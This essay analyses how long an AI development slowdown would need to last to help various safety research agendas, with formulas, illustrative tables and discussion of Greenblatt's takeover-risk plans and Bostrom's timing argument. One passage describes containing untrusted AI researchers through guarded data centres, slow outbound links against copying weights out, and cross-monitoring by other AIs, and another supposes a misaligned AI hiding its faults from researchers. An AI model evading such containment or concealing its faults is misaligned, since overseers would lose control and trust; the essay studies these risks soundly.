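How quickly this happens depends on what share of algorithmic research relies on large experiments. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion puts it at about 90 per cent. Suppose that without a halt, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, and that a halt stops only the part of this progress that needs large experiments.

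| Share of progress that needs large experiments | Compute needed after a ten-year halt |
|---|---|
| 90% | One-third of the original amount |
| 50% | 1/243 |
| None | About 1/59,000 |

In the first case, existing safety research would probably still be useful after ten years. In the other two, AI built after the halt might have little in common with the models researchers had been studying.

Kokotajlo's team accepts that published algorithms would reach secret projects. It very roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47 per cent if auditors edited what left the guarded site, and 14 per cent if researchers could not leave. The team still prefers openness, partly because a company that must share every discovery gains less from racing to make one. A commenter who wants legal limits on sharing such discoveries replied that most AI advances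 came from researchers who gave their ideas away, as Google's did when they published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The commenter also pointed out that governments have long restricted what experts may publish about radar and nuclear weapons.

Openness would at least let safety researchers see new designs early. They could compare small versions and recommend the easiest to understand. The transparency supplement describes a hypothetical case in which governments decide whether to allow a design that learns from fewer examples but is also more interpretable. Comparing designs would be more useful than perfecting tools for the old models, although safety results from small models may not hold for large ones.

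Agent theory has its best opportunity to help here, because a theory that applies to many designs could guide researchers before anyone builds the new kind of AI at full scale. But the theory would be public too, and a better understanding of how agents learn could help someone invent the efficient algorithm that people fear. Theorists would need to decide what to publish before they knew which results were dangerous.

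## How long slowdowns last and what each added year is worth

A three-year slowdown may delay dangerous AI by much less than three years, because developers can stockpile chips and improve algorithms during it, then catch up quickly when it ends. To judge a slowdown, people therefore need to estimate how much later dangerous AI would arrive, after accounting for this catch-up.

In Plan A, the slowdown delays superintelligence by almost as long as it lasts. According to AI Futures Project, a deal that starts in 2029 and holds for about 11 years moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But the deal never collapses in that scenario, so nobody gets to race with everything that accumulated during the slowdown.

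### How a three-year pause can buy less than one year

Suppose that training compute normally doubles every year and better algorithms triple the usefulness of each unit of compute, so training becomes six times as powerful each year. Suppose also that dangerous AI is four years away at this rate. Governments then ban large training runs for three years, while factories keep making chips and algorithmic research continues at half its usual pace.

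When the ban ends, developers have 2³ = 8 times as many chips as when it began, and their algorithms are 3^1.5 = 5.2 times as efficient. The combined increase of about 42 times equals 2.1 years of normal progress, and developers can use all of it in their next training run. Dangerous AI is then 1.9 years away, so it arrives 4.9 years after the ban began instead of four. The three-year ban therefore delays it by 0.9 years.

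The same assumptions give a general formula for the years bought, B:

B = L × (1 − 0.39c − 0.61a)

L is the length of the pause, c is the fraction of normal growth in chips that continues during it, and a is the same fraction for algorithms. The two weights are the shares of normal progress that come from chips and from algorithms.

| What continues during a three-year pause | Years bought |
|---|---|
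| Nothing | 3.0 |
| Algorithmic research at half pace | 2.1 |
| Chip production | 1.8 |
| Chip production, and algorithmic research at half pace | 0.9 |
| Both at full pace | 0 |

Plan A would allow a large compute overhang, which is the stock of chips that builds up during a slowdown. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that the participating countries would cap growth in the production of computing hardware and robots at "only" fourfold a year. At that rate, production would be 64 times as high after three years. That's why Plan A relies so heavily on each side being able to destroy the other's new data centres.

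Nobody can destroy a published algorithm, so a in the formula may be harder to control. A commenter on the AI Futures Project launch post doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a training technique that makes its models subtly smarter, and other companies copy the technique before American officials have understood the problem and raised it with India. A reply quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is more reassuring about sudden leaps, because new designs have rarely worked with far less compute than frontier models use.

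A slowdown could also delay AI by more years than it lasts. The commenter who distrusts regulators would rather destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that equip them, and disperse the teams who know how to build them. The commenter thinks developers would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI again. If rebuilding took ten years, a five-year halt would delay that training by about 15 years, ignoring any progress in algorithms.

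Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips might give a country a large advantage in a world without data centres, though it gives little in a world full of them. The commenter thought spies would probably find such a project, and that most of its chips would break within about five years anyway.

Even a correct count of added years doesn't show which models researchers will have during them. In the example above, researchers gain three years with today's models but lose about two with stronger ones. That is a good trade for someone trying to understand an existing network, but a poor one for anyone who agrees with Belrose that researchers learn most from new models.

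### Three ways research gains from time

Some research produces about the same benefit every year. Other research has diminishing returns, because people find the easiest improvements first. A third kind is worth nothing until somebody completes it.

| Agenda | Likely shape | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Diminishing | Developers fix the easiest faults first |
| Full interpretability | Steady, with a threshold at the end | Each part that people understand helps, but a hidden goal could be in the rest |
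| Verification technology | Threshold at two or three years | States need working devices |
| Theory of agents | Threshold at ten years or more | Half a theory may not support any design |
| Genetic enhancement | Threshold at 20 years or more | Children have to grow up |

Nobody has measured these curves, and real projects are less regular. If Nesov is right that AI systems can take over unfinished theory, every year of work on agent theory adds some value, and its threshold is less strict.

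### The chance that a slowdown lasts long enough

For a project with a threshold, the average length of a slowdown can be misleading, since what counts is the chance of an unusually long one. If a slowdown is equally likely to end in any year, however long it has already lasted, the chance that it reaches t years is

P = e^(−t/m)

where m is the average length. With an average of three years, the chance of reaching ten is about 4 per cent. With an average of ten years, it is 37 per cent.

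Suppose researchers had a three-year head start on a ten-year project, so they needed seven more years. Their chance of finishing during the slowdown would rise from 4 to 10 per cent if slowdowns lasted three years on average, and from 37 to 50 per cent if they lasted ten. If the average is m years, a head start of k years multiplies the chance by e^(k/m), whatever the total length of the project. A head start therefore makes the biggest proportional difference when slowdowns are short, but adds more percentage points when they are long (13 against 6 here).

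The slowdown's length in calendar time is the right measure here because the project is finished before AI development starts to catch up. If dangerous AI were still a year or two away when the slowdown ended, researchers could use that time too, but a large overhang would shorten it.

The next table compares the three shapes. The diminishing case assumes that a full year of work achieves 63 per cent of what the project could ever achieve.

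| Shape of research value | Expected value, average of three years | Expected value, average of ten years | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 75% of the maximum | 91% of the maximum | 1.2 times |
| Steady, 1 point a year | 3 points | 10 points | 3.3 times |
| Threshold at ten years | 4% of the maximum | 37% of the maximum | 10 times |
| Threshold at 20 years | 0.1% of the maximum | 14% of the maximum | 106 times |

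Once a slowdown happens, safety engineers gain little if it lasts longer, while the value of genetic enhancement depends almost entirely on how long it lasts. Someone choosing agent theory should probably spend less effort estimating whether a slowdown will happen and more estimating how long it would last.

The constant rate is a convenient assumption with little evidence for it. Most past moratoria and AI winters ended within about six years, but an AI treaty might become more secure once thousands of inspectors were at work, or collapse when a new president took office. The time a slowdown has already lasted is also evidence about how long it will continue. Suppose the rate is constant, but a forecaster thinks the average slowdown is equally likely to be three years or ten. The slowdown then has a 40 per cent chance of lasting five years. If it does, the ten-year average becomes more likely,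 and the chance of another five years rises to 51 per cent.

### How much risk the extra years remove

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives rough numerical estimates of what more time and political will could achieve. He describes four plans and a fifth case in which hardly anyone tries. His Plan A resembles the later proposal from Kokotajlo's team.

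| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company, using its lead over competitors | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Whatever the team can get |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

He estimates a takeover risk of 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. If time explained the whole difference of 68 percentage points, each of the ten years would be worth 6.8 points on average. That overstates the value of time, because Plan A also has far more people, money and cooperation. If these accounted for half of the difference, an added year would be worth 3.4 points.

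The average also doesn't show which years help most. In the logistic model, each year reduces the odds of a takeover by the same proportion. For the probability to fall from 75 to 7 per cent in ten years, the odds must fall by about 31 per cent a year. The third and fourth years would then each lower the probability by about 9 percentage points, and the tenth by only 3.

Greenblatt's analysis raises two problems for slow research. First, he estimates that only a 7 per cent risk remains under Plan A, so further work can remove at most 7 points. The earlier worked example assumed that agent theory would remove 4 points in a slowdown, which is more than half of that. Second, he concludes that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, where safety researchers have months at most. None of the slow agendas could finish in that time unless AI systems did much of the work.

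### AI labour during a pause

Estimates of how much time is enough depend mainly on who does the research. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo rejected the idea that three months could be enough and thought even a year probably wouldn't be. He doubted that a decade of work by humans alone would be enough, but he could imagine a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, finishing in a few years.

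Three years at that speed would give each AI researcher 300 years of thinking time. The condition that these systems are already aligned is hard to meet. *How hard a problem is alignment* considers whether people will finish alignment in time and answers "Very likely not".

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how Plan A would use AI systems as researchers without fully trusting them. Developers would pause once the systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and keep them in guarded data centres with outgoing connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Developers would first use the AI researchers to find ways to make AI more trustworthy, then give the improved systems about ten years to work on the harder problems. Alexander accepts that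 none of these precautions would contain a true superintelligence.

In one sketch of a finite pause, choosing which AI system to use for safety research involves a trade-off between speed and danger. In its made-up example, the weakest suitable system speeds up the research tenfold and carries a 0.2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe for each year of use. A stronger system gives a twentyfold speed-up with a 1 per cent annual risk, and a third gives a fortyfold one with a 5 per cent annual risk.

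To extend the example, suppose alignment needs the equivalent of 40 years of human research. The last two columns show the chance of finishing the work during the slowdown without a catastrophe.

| Speed-up | Time needed | Chance if the slowdown is sure to last | Chance if it lasts three years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 years | 99% | 26% |
| 20 times | 2 years | 98% | 50% |
| 40 times | 1 year | 95% | 68% |

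If the slowdown is secure, researchers should use the weakest system and take four years, but if it could end at any time, the most dangerous system gives them the best chance. Making a deal more stable would therefore reduce risk even if the deal lasted no longer, because nobody would need to hurry.

The sketch's author thinks the quality of management could change the speed of safety research by more than a factor of ten. On that view, one year under an excellent safety researcher is better than three under the average head of an AI company, and takes far less diplomacy to arrange. A critic replied that AI systems may become dangerous before they are much help, in which case the example's risk estimates are far too low. Another reader thought everyone would probably die soon after a fixed-length pause ended, so a three-year pause would be worth three times as much as a one-year pause because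 everyone would live two years longer.

### Twenty-five years or more

Others think alignment is so hard that even a decade of work by AI researchers wouldn't solve it. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion suspects people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Some people with such views want to gain more than 25 years and use them to make humans more intelligent.

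The commenter defends this plan with a thought experiment. If everyone's IQ were three standard deviations (45 points) lower, people would probably never notice the danger of superintelligence, even if they eventually built one. People with IQs 45 points above ours might likewise see options that nobody has thought of yet. The enhanced people could then decide whether to build superintelligence at all, or might instead copy the brains of some wise people into computers.

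Kokotajlo thinks that raising a whole population's intelligence this much would take at least 40 years, because most parents would wait until the first enhanced children had grown up before accepting the technology. He worries that enhanced people would also race to build AI, since many people building it at Anthropic and OpenAI already have very high IQs. He would expect other improvements to help as much, such as lie detectors that anyone can inspect, better public debate, or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe. The commenter thinks all of these would help much less, except perhaps better public debate, which would itself require smarter people.

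They were partly discussing different projects. A small group of enhanced researchers might be ready in a little over 20 years, while an enhanced population would take at least 40. If slowdowns last ten years on average and end at a constant rate, a slowdown has a 14 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 2 per cent chance of lasting 40. Even with an average of 30 years, the chances are 51 and 26 per cent.

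Methods that work on adults would need far less time, but they now look less promising. The writer kman, who had argued that gene editing could significantly raise adult intelligence, said in the same discussion that the proposal had been much too optimistic and would need major breakthroughs in editing genes and in getting the edits into the brain.

A very long slowdown could also help without enhancement if the world became more peaceful. The commenter who wants to dismantle the chip supply chain hopes that in a century the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Alexander instead expects some dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, to grow until further delay adds more risk than it removes. Verification would also fail once someone could train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers. He thinks these problems allow for decades of delay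 but not centuries.

### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for much shorter pauses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, people would live longer on average by launching whenever

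(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. They should accept any risk below about 97 per cent.

In Bostrom's models where people can wait for safer AI, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He also expects a pause to be most useful after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then study the real system, and he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress for several years after that. On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years.

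This weakens the case for agent theory, because Bostrom puts fundamental research on alignment and the development of new kinds of AI in the last and slowest phase, when waiting usually does more harm than good. But he assumes that researchers can solve most safety problems quickly once they have the finished system. Someone who expects a misaligned AI to hide its faults has little reason to accept that assumption.

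The best length of a slowdown depends greatly on whose interests count, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, and that one person in 40 dies each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 4 points, while the deaths during that year are about as bad as 2 points of extra risk, so waiting is worthwhile. After about three years, when the risk is down to 10 per cent, the benefit and harm of another year are equal. If instead only human extinction counts, and other causes have a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it each year, the best wait is 17 years. With the same rate of safety progress, the remaining risk is then about 0.4 per cent.

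*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole. It also finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks, so the people deciding when to launch AGI may prefer an earlier date than humanity should.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström finds the push for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own claims are more limited than a general case for speed. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he said he had left the analysis of existential risk for future work and that other important factors would also affect the best timeline.

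Even under Bostrom's assumptions, a medical breakthrough could justify a long slowdown. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and face a smaller risk of dying during that wait than they now face in ten years.

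## Weighting research agendas across all the scenarios

Researchers and funders have to choose an agenda before they know whether AI development will slow down, why, or for how long. Several published models compare work suited to short AI timelines with work suited to long ones. They don't weigh the different reasons a timeline might be long, so anyone using them to value research that depends on a slowdown has to add that step.

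### Leverage on short and long timelines

In its January 2026 research note, Forethought compares timelines only by leverage, leaving aside how likely each one is. It considers two ways to improve the long-term future: making an AI takeover less likely, and making the future better if there is no takeover, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Leverage against takeover is the reduction in risk times the value of the future, as in the expected-value formula. For work on the future itself, leverage is the size of the improvement times the chance that no takeover happens.

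Work against takeover probably has the most leverage if the full automation of AI research is two to ten years away. People who can start direct work immediately should aim at the short end of that range, because few others will be ready in time. Donors should aim at the long end, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and a slower transition might let them fund research by large numbers of AIs that people can still control. Work on improving the future itself probably has the most leverage if full automation is more than ten years away, mainly because a takeover is then less likely and any improvement has a better chance of lasting.

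Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the note, each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on success in the rows above it. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell.

| | AI research automated by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
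| Enough people with good values have influence | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| They reflect well and can cooperate with others | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| Published product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

MacAskill's totals are a fifth to a third of Taylor's, mostly because of the third row. But the choice between timelines depends only on the ratios between each person's own totals, and both give 2035 the highest total. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points or so. This comparison doesn't yet account for how likely each case is.

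Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this lowers Taylor's estimate of how much better 2035 is than 2045 from 93 to 75 per cent, but doesn't change the ranking. A larger worry is that Taylor and MacAskill think they could easily have ranked 2027 first on a different day.

The note gives a date of 2035 the same leverage whether an AI winter or slow, steady progress caused it. But the two cases differ greatly for theorists, who could lose their grants in an AI winter.

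### How fast to spend

Spending models turn a forecast of when AI will arrive into a yearly budget. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) presents a simple one. It assumes that donations stop mattering once AI transforms the world and that a donor would ideally give the same amount every year until then. If AI is equally likely to transform the world in five years or in ten, the donor spreads half the money evenly over five years and the other half over ten. The donor therefore gives 15 per cent of the original sum in each of the first five years and 5 per cent in each of the next five. If the forecast has a median of seven years and a realistic spread, the donor gives about 20 per cent in the first year and less each year after that.

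In an earlier toy model by Dickens (2021), from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the donor can invest unspent money. The best spending rate peaks at about 3 per cent of capital a year if the median date for AGI is around 2050, and at 5 per cent if it is ten years away.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, has the most detailed model. In it, a single funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, and the accumulated research and influence lose value over time. Together they determine the chance of success through an S-shaped curve. The best spending rate for the 2020s ranged from about 5 to 35 per cent of capital a year. Both extremes assumed that safety was hard, but AGI was far off in the low case and expected around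 2030 in the high case. The AI safety community was spending at most 3 per cent.

Cook and Corlouer also tested saving money for a late AGI while expecting an early one, which resembles betting on a slowdown. This was only occasionally the best plan. The current chance of success had to be very low, and the funder had to be able to reach a steep part of the curve within a few decades, with little risk of other catastrophes in the meantime. Influence over developers also had to matter little or stay affordable. A funder who would remain at the flat bottom of the curve regardless should spend at a steadier rate.

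The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The starting wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after the model appeared. In the main version, halving the funder's money cuts the discounted chance of success from 32 to 22 per cent.

All three models would give a donor the same budget whether a treaty or a market crash delayed AI by ten years, although private savings would matter much more to researchers after a crash. One commenter urged Dickens to allow for returns of 50 to 100 per cent a year from funds that bet on AI. Dickens distrusted the extrapolation, and money invested that way would probably also shrink in a slowdown that left researchers short of funds.

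Cook and Corlouer assume the funder cannot change when AGI arrives, so their model leaves out spending that makes a slowdown more likely.

### A worked example

The next table adds the causes and applies the expected-value formula to three agendas. All numbers are illustrative. The agenda columns show by how many percentage points each agenda would reduce the risk of an AI takeover in each scenario.

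| Scenario | Probability | Safety engineering | Full interpretability | Theory of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Coordinated halt | 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Regulatory brake | 15% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Scaling plateau | 12% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Investment bust | 8% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| **Expected reduction** | | **0.50** | **0.53** | **0.62** |

Theory ranks first even though it has almost no value in the most likely scenario. A plateau contributes 0.24 points to its total, a halt 0.15 and a bust 0.12. Nearly 60 per cent of its value comes from slowdowns that nobody would have chosen.

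Some of the inputs favour theory. The 1.5 points in a bust depend on theorists keeping their jobs and on the bust lasting long enough for them to finish, though the two AI winters lasted about six years each on the usual dates. Theory gains so little from a brake because many brakes would last only a few months. The 15 per cent chance of a brake has to include these short ones, since the earlier rough estimate for a brake that delays AI by a year or more was 3 per cent.

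The table omits two of the five agendas. Genetic enhancement needs at least 20 years, and hardly any of these slowdowns would last that long. Verification technology would work mainly by making a halt more likely or more durable, so it would change the probabilities in the table. On the pessimistic assumptions used earlier, making a halt just one percentage point more likely would cut risk by about half a point, as much as safety engineering does here in total.

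### Which beliefs decide the ranking

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the order of the research agendas. The second and third rows below exclude some slowdowns and add their probability to "no slowdown".

| Change | Safety engineering | Full interpretability | Theory of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| No chance of a plateau or a bust | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| No chance of a halt or a brake | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
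| 15 points move from no slowdown to a halt | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| Busts end too soon to help theory | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Theory helps a fifth less in every slowdown | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Theory ranks last for someone who dismisses plateaus and busts, but first by a wide margin for someone who gives a long halt a 20 per cent chance. Between these views, theory ranks first only for people who take both deliberate and accidental slowdowns seriously, because safety engineering ranks first if either kind is impossible.

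The probability of a plateau matters most. If it falls and the whole difference goes to "no slowdown", theory stays ahead until the probability of a plateau drops to about 6 per cent. The error in the last row is harder to rule out, because nobody can say whether theory would cut risk by 2 points in a plateau or by 1.6. An error of that size in each slowdown is enough to put interpretability first.

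The example also assumes that the future is equally valuable in every scenario. Safety engineering would overtake theory only if futures after a slowdown were worth about a third less than futures without one. In Taylor's estimates, a future with AI research automated by 2045 is worth 25 to 33 per cent less than one with automation by 2027, depending on which total for 2045 is right. A very long delay could therefore come close to that threshold. MacAskill's estimates for the two dates are almost equal. Neither set of estimates describes deliberate slowdowns, so they are only a rough guide to how much this assumption might matter.

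### Counting each slowdown once

Every possible future should belong to exactly one row, which takes some care because slowdowns overlap.

The plateau and bust rows in the example add up to 20 per cent, which would be right if a plateau had a 12 per cent chance, a bust 14 per cent and both together 6 per cent. A forecaster who entered 12 and 14, and lowered "no slowdown" to 54 per cent so the column still added up, would value theory at 0.70 points instead of 0.62. This mistake favours slow research because it counts the helpful years twice when a plateau and a bust happen together.

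A more exact table would have separate rows for a plateau alone (6 per cent), a bust alone (8 per cent) and both together (6 per cent). The combined row needs its own estimates because a slowdown with both causes should last about as long as the longer of the two, but researchers would have only the money left after the bust. If theory cut risk by 1.5 points in the combined case, theory's total would be 0.59.

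Slowdowns can also follow one another. A bust in 2028 might end in 2030, and governments might agree to a halt in 2032. The forecaster can give such a sequence its own row or assign it to whichever slowdown adds more years. A warning shot should not have its own row, because the chances of a brake and a halt already include its effect.

Before combining probabilities from different sources, a forecaster has to choose one period and one minimum slowdown length for all of them. For example, the 25 per cent rate from the AI winters covers ten years, while the 5 to 20 per cent that Kokotajlo's team gave for something like Plan A has no deadline. It also helps to estimate the chance of no slowdown separately. If that estimate and the slowdown rows add up to much more than 100 per cent, some futures are probably in the table twice.

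### Why the answer is still a mix

A ranking shows where the next researcher or dollar does the most good, and the answer changes as people act on it. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling research spending produces only 1.23 times as much progress, so progress grows with spending to the power of 0.3. If this holds for each agenda, and each total in the example is what that agenda would achieve with the whole budget, then each agenda's best share of the budget is proportional to its total raised to the power 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43.

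| Beliefs | Safety engineering | Full interpretability | Theory of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| No chance of a plateau or a bust | 46% | 36% | 19% |
| 15 points move to a halt | 18% | 30% | 52% |

Theory's share varies a lot but never reaches zero or 100 per cent. In the original example, this mix cuts risk by about 1.18 points, compared with 0.62 if theory gets all the funding. The exact shares matter much less than having a mix. Giving each agenda a third comes within 2 per cent of the best result under all three sets of beliefs, so a funder who distrusts the example's numbers would lose little by splitting equally.

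That result depends on how fast returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer consider exponents from 0.1 to 0.6 plausible, and at 0.6 theory's share in the original example rises to 44 per cent. The calculation also adds up the agendas' benefits, which overstates the total if two of them would prevent the same takeover. A project that is worth little until somebody finishes it may also need a minimum number of people. If a third of the budget is too little to complete a theory of agents, the funder should give that project either more money or none.

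The best choice of agenda also depends on what a person is good at. In the original example, theory is worth only 23 per cent more than safety engineering, so someone who is a quarter more productive as an engineer than as a theorist would contribute more by staying in engineering. Delaney suggests that people already at frontier companies or in important government jobs should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree about how likely each timeline is.

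In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord makes a similar case for mixing across the whole community. In March 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps roughly 80 per cent of its value. It would lose much more under the shorter forecasts of late 2026. Ord guessed that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. He also worried that people in AI safety were betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it.

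The causes of slowdowns are correlated, which gives funders another reason to keep several agendas going. Bad news about scaling would make both a plateau and a bust more likely, and a severe incident would make both a brake and a halt more likely. If such an incident doubled the chance of each, the totals in the example would become 0.51 for safety engineering, 0.66 for interpretability and 0.79 for theory. A single event can therefore change the best allocation substantially within weeks, but a funder who had closed the theory programme after a run of strong new models would need years to train new theorists.

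The correlations between scenarios also limit the value of theory. A plateau makes a halt less likely because the danger seems further off, so the two scenarios that add most to theory's value tend not to occur together.

### Intuition in the form of numbers

Critics may say that such a table adds nothing to the guesses that went into it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls such subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". The essay argues that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good record on similar questions, and that forecasts of AI catastrophe have none of these. In a 2022 tournament, a relatively worried AI expert and a relatively relaxed superforecaster gave probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of at least 100, even after months of trying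 to persuade each other.

A forecaster's good record on other questions would not help much either. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that a perfect forecaster was better than one who was perfect except for never going below 1 per cent. A forecaster who always gave a halt at least a 1 per cent chance could therefore be badly wrong without anyone being able to prove it.

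Much of this criticism applies to the worked example. Forecasters have some relevant history for busts but almost none for a long halt between rival powers. The estimates of what each agenda would achieve are weaker still, because nobody has measured how much a theory of agents reduces the risk of a takeover. People can also adjust the inputs until their favourite agenda ranks first, so they should write them down before calculating the totals.

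But *AI as Normal Technology* objects mainly to using such numbers to justify public policy, and accepts that forecasts may help private decision makers. A researcher choosing an agenda doesn't need to convince every reasonable citizen. They do have to choose something, and their choice depends on a probability even if they refuse to write one down.

Writing the numbers down in a table shows which belief a choice depends on. Without the table, two people who both favour theory might think they agree, even though one favours it because she expects a treaty and the other because he expects AI progress to plateau. Only he should reconsider if the next generation of models improves as fast as the last, and only she should if the US and China stop talking.

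The essay recommends policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates. Safety engineering is the safest choice by that standard because its total stays between 0.48 and 0.52 in every test above, while theory's ranges from 0.28 to 1.05. It still isn't the best choice on average for someone who believes the original inputs.

A single probability also doesn't show how much of it reflects ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which people have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The natural estimate of the probability of rolling a star is one in three, the share of stars on the sides they have seen. The evidence supports a belief of one in six, since only one side certainly has a star, and a plausibility of four in six, since each of the three unseen sides might have one too. The gap between belief and plausibility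 measures how much people don't know about the die.

The same method can replace the 5 per cent chance of a halt with a range. Suppose the evidence supports a belief of only 2 per cent in a long halt but leaves it plausible up to 30 per cent. If the other slowdowns stay as in the example, theory comes first throughout that range, so further work on the probability of a halt would not change the ranking. For someone who rules out plateaus and busts, theory comes first only if the chance of a halt is above about 14 per cent. That is well inside the range, so this person cannot rank the agendas until they know more about the politics of a halt.
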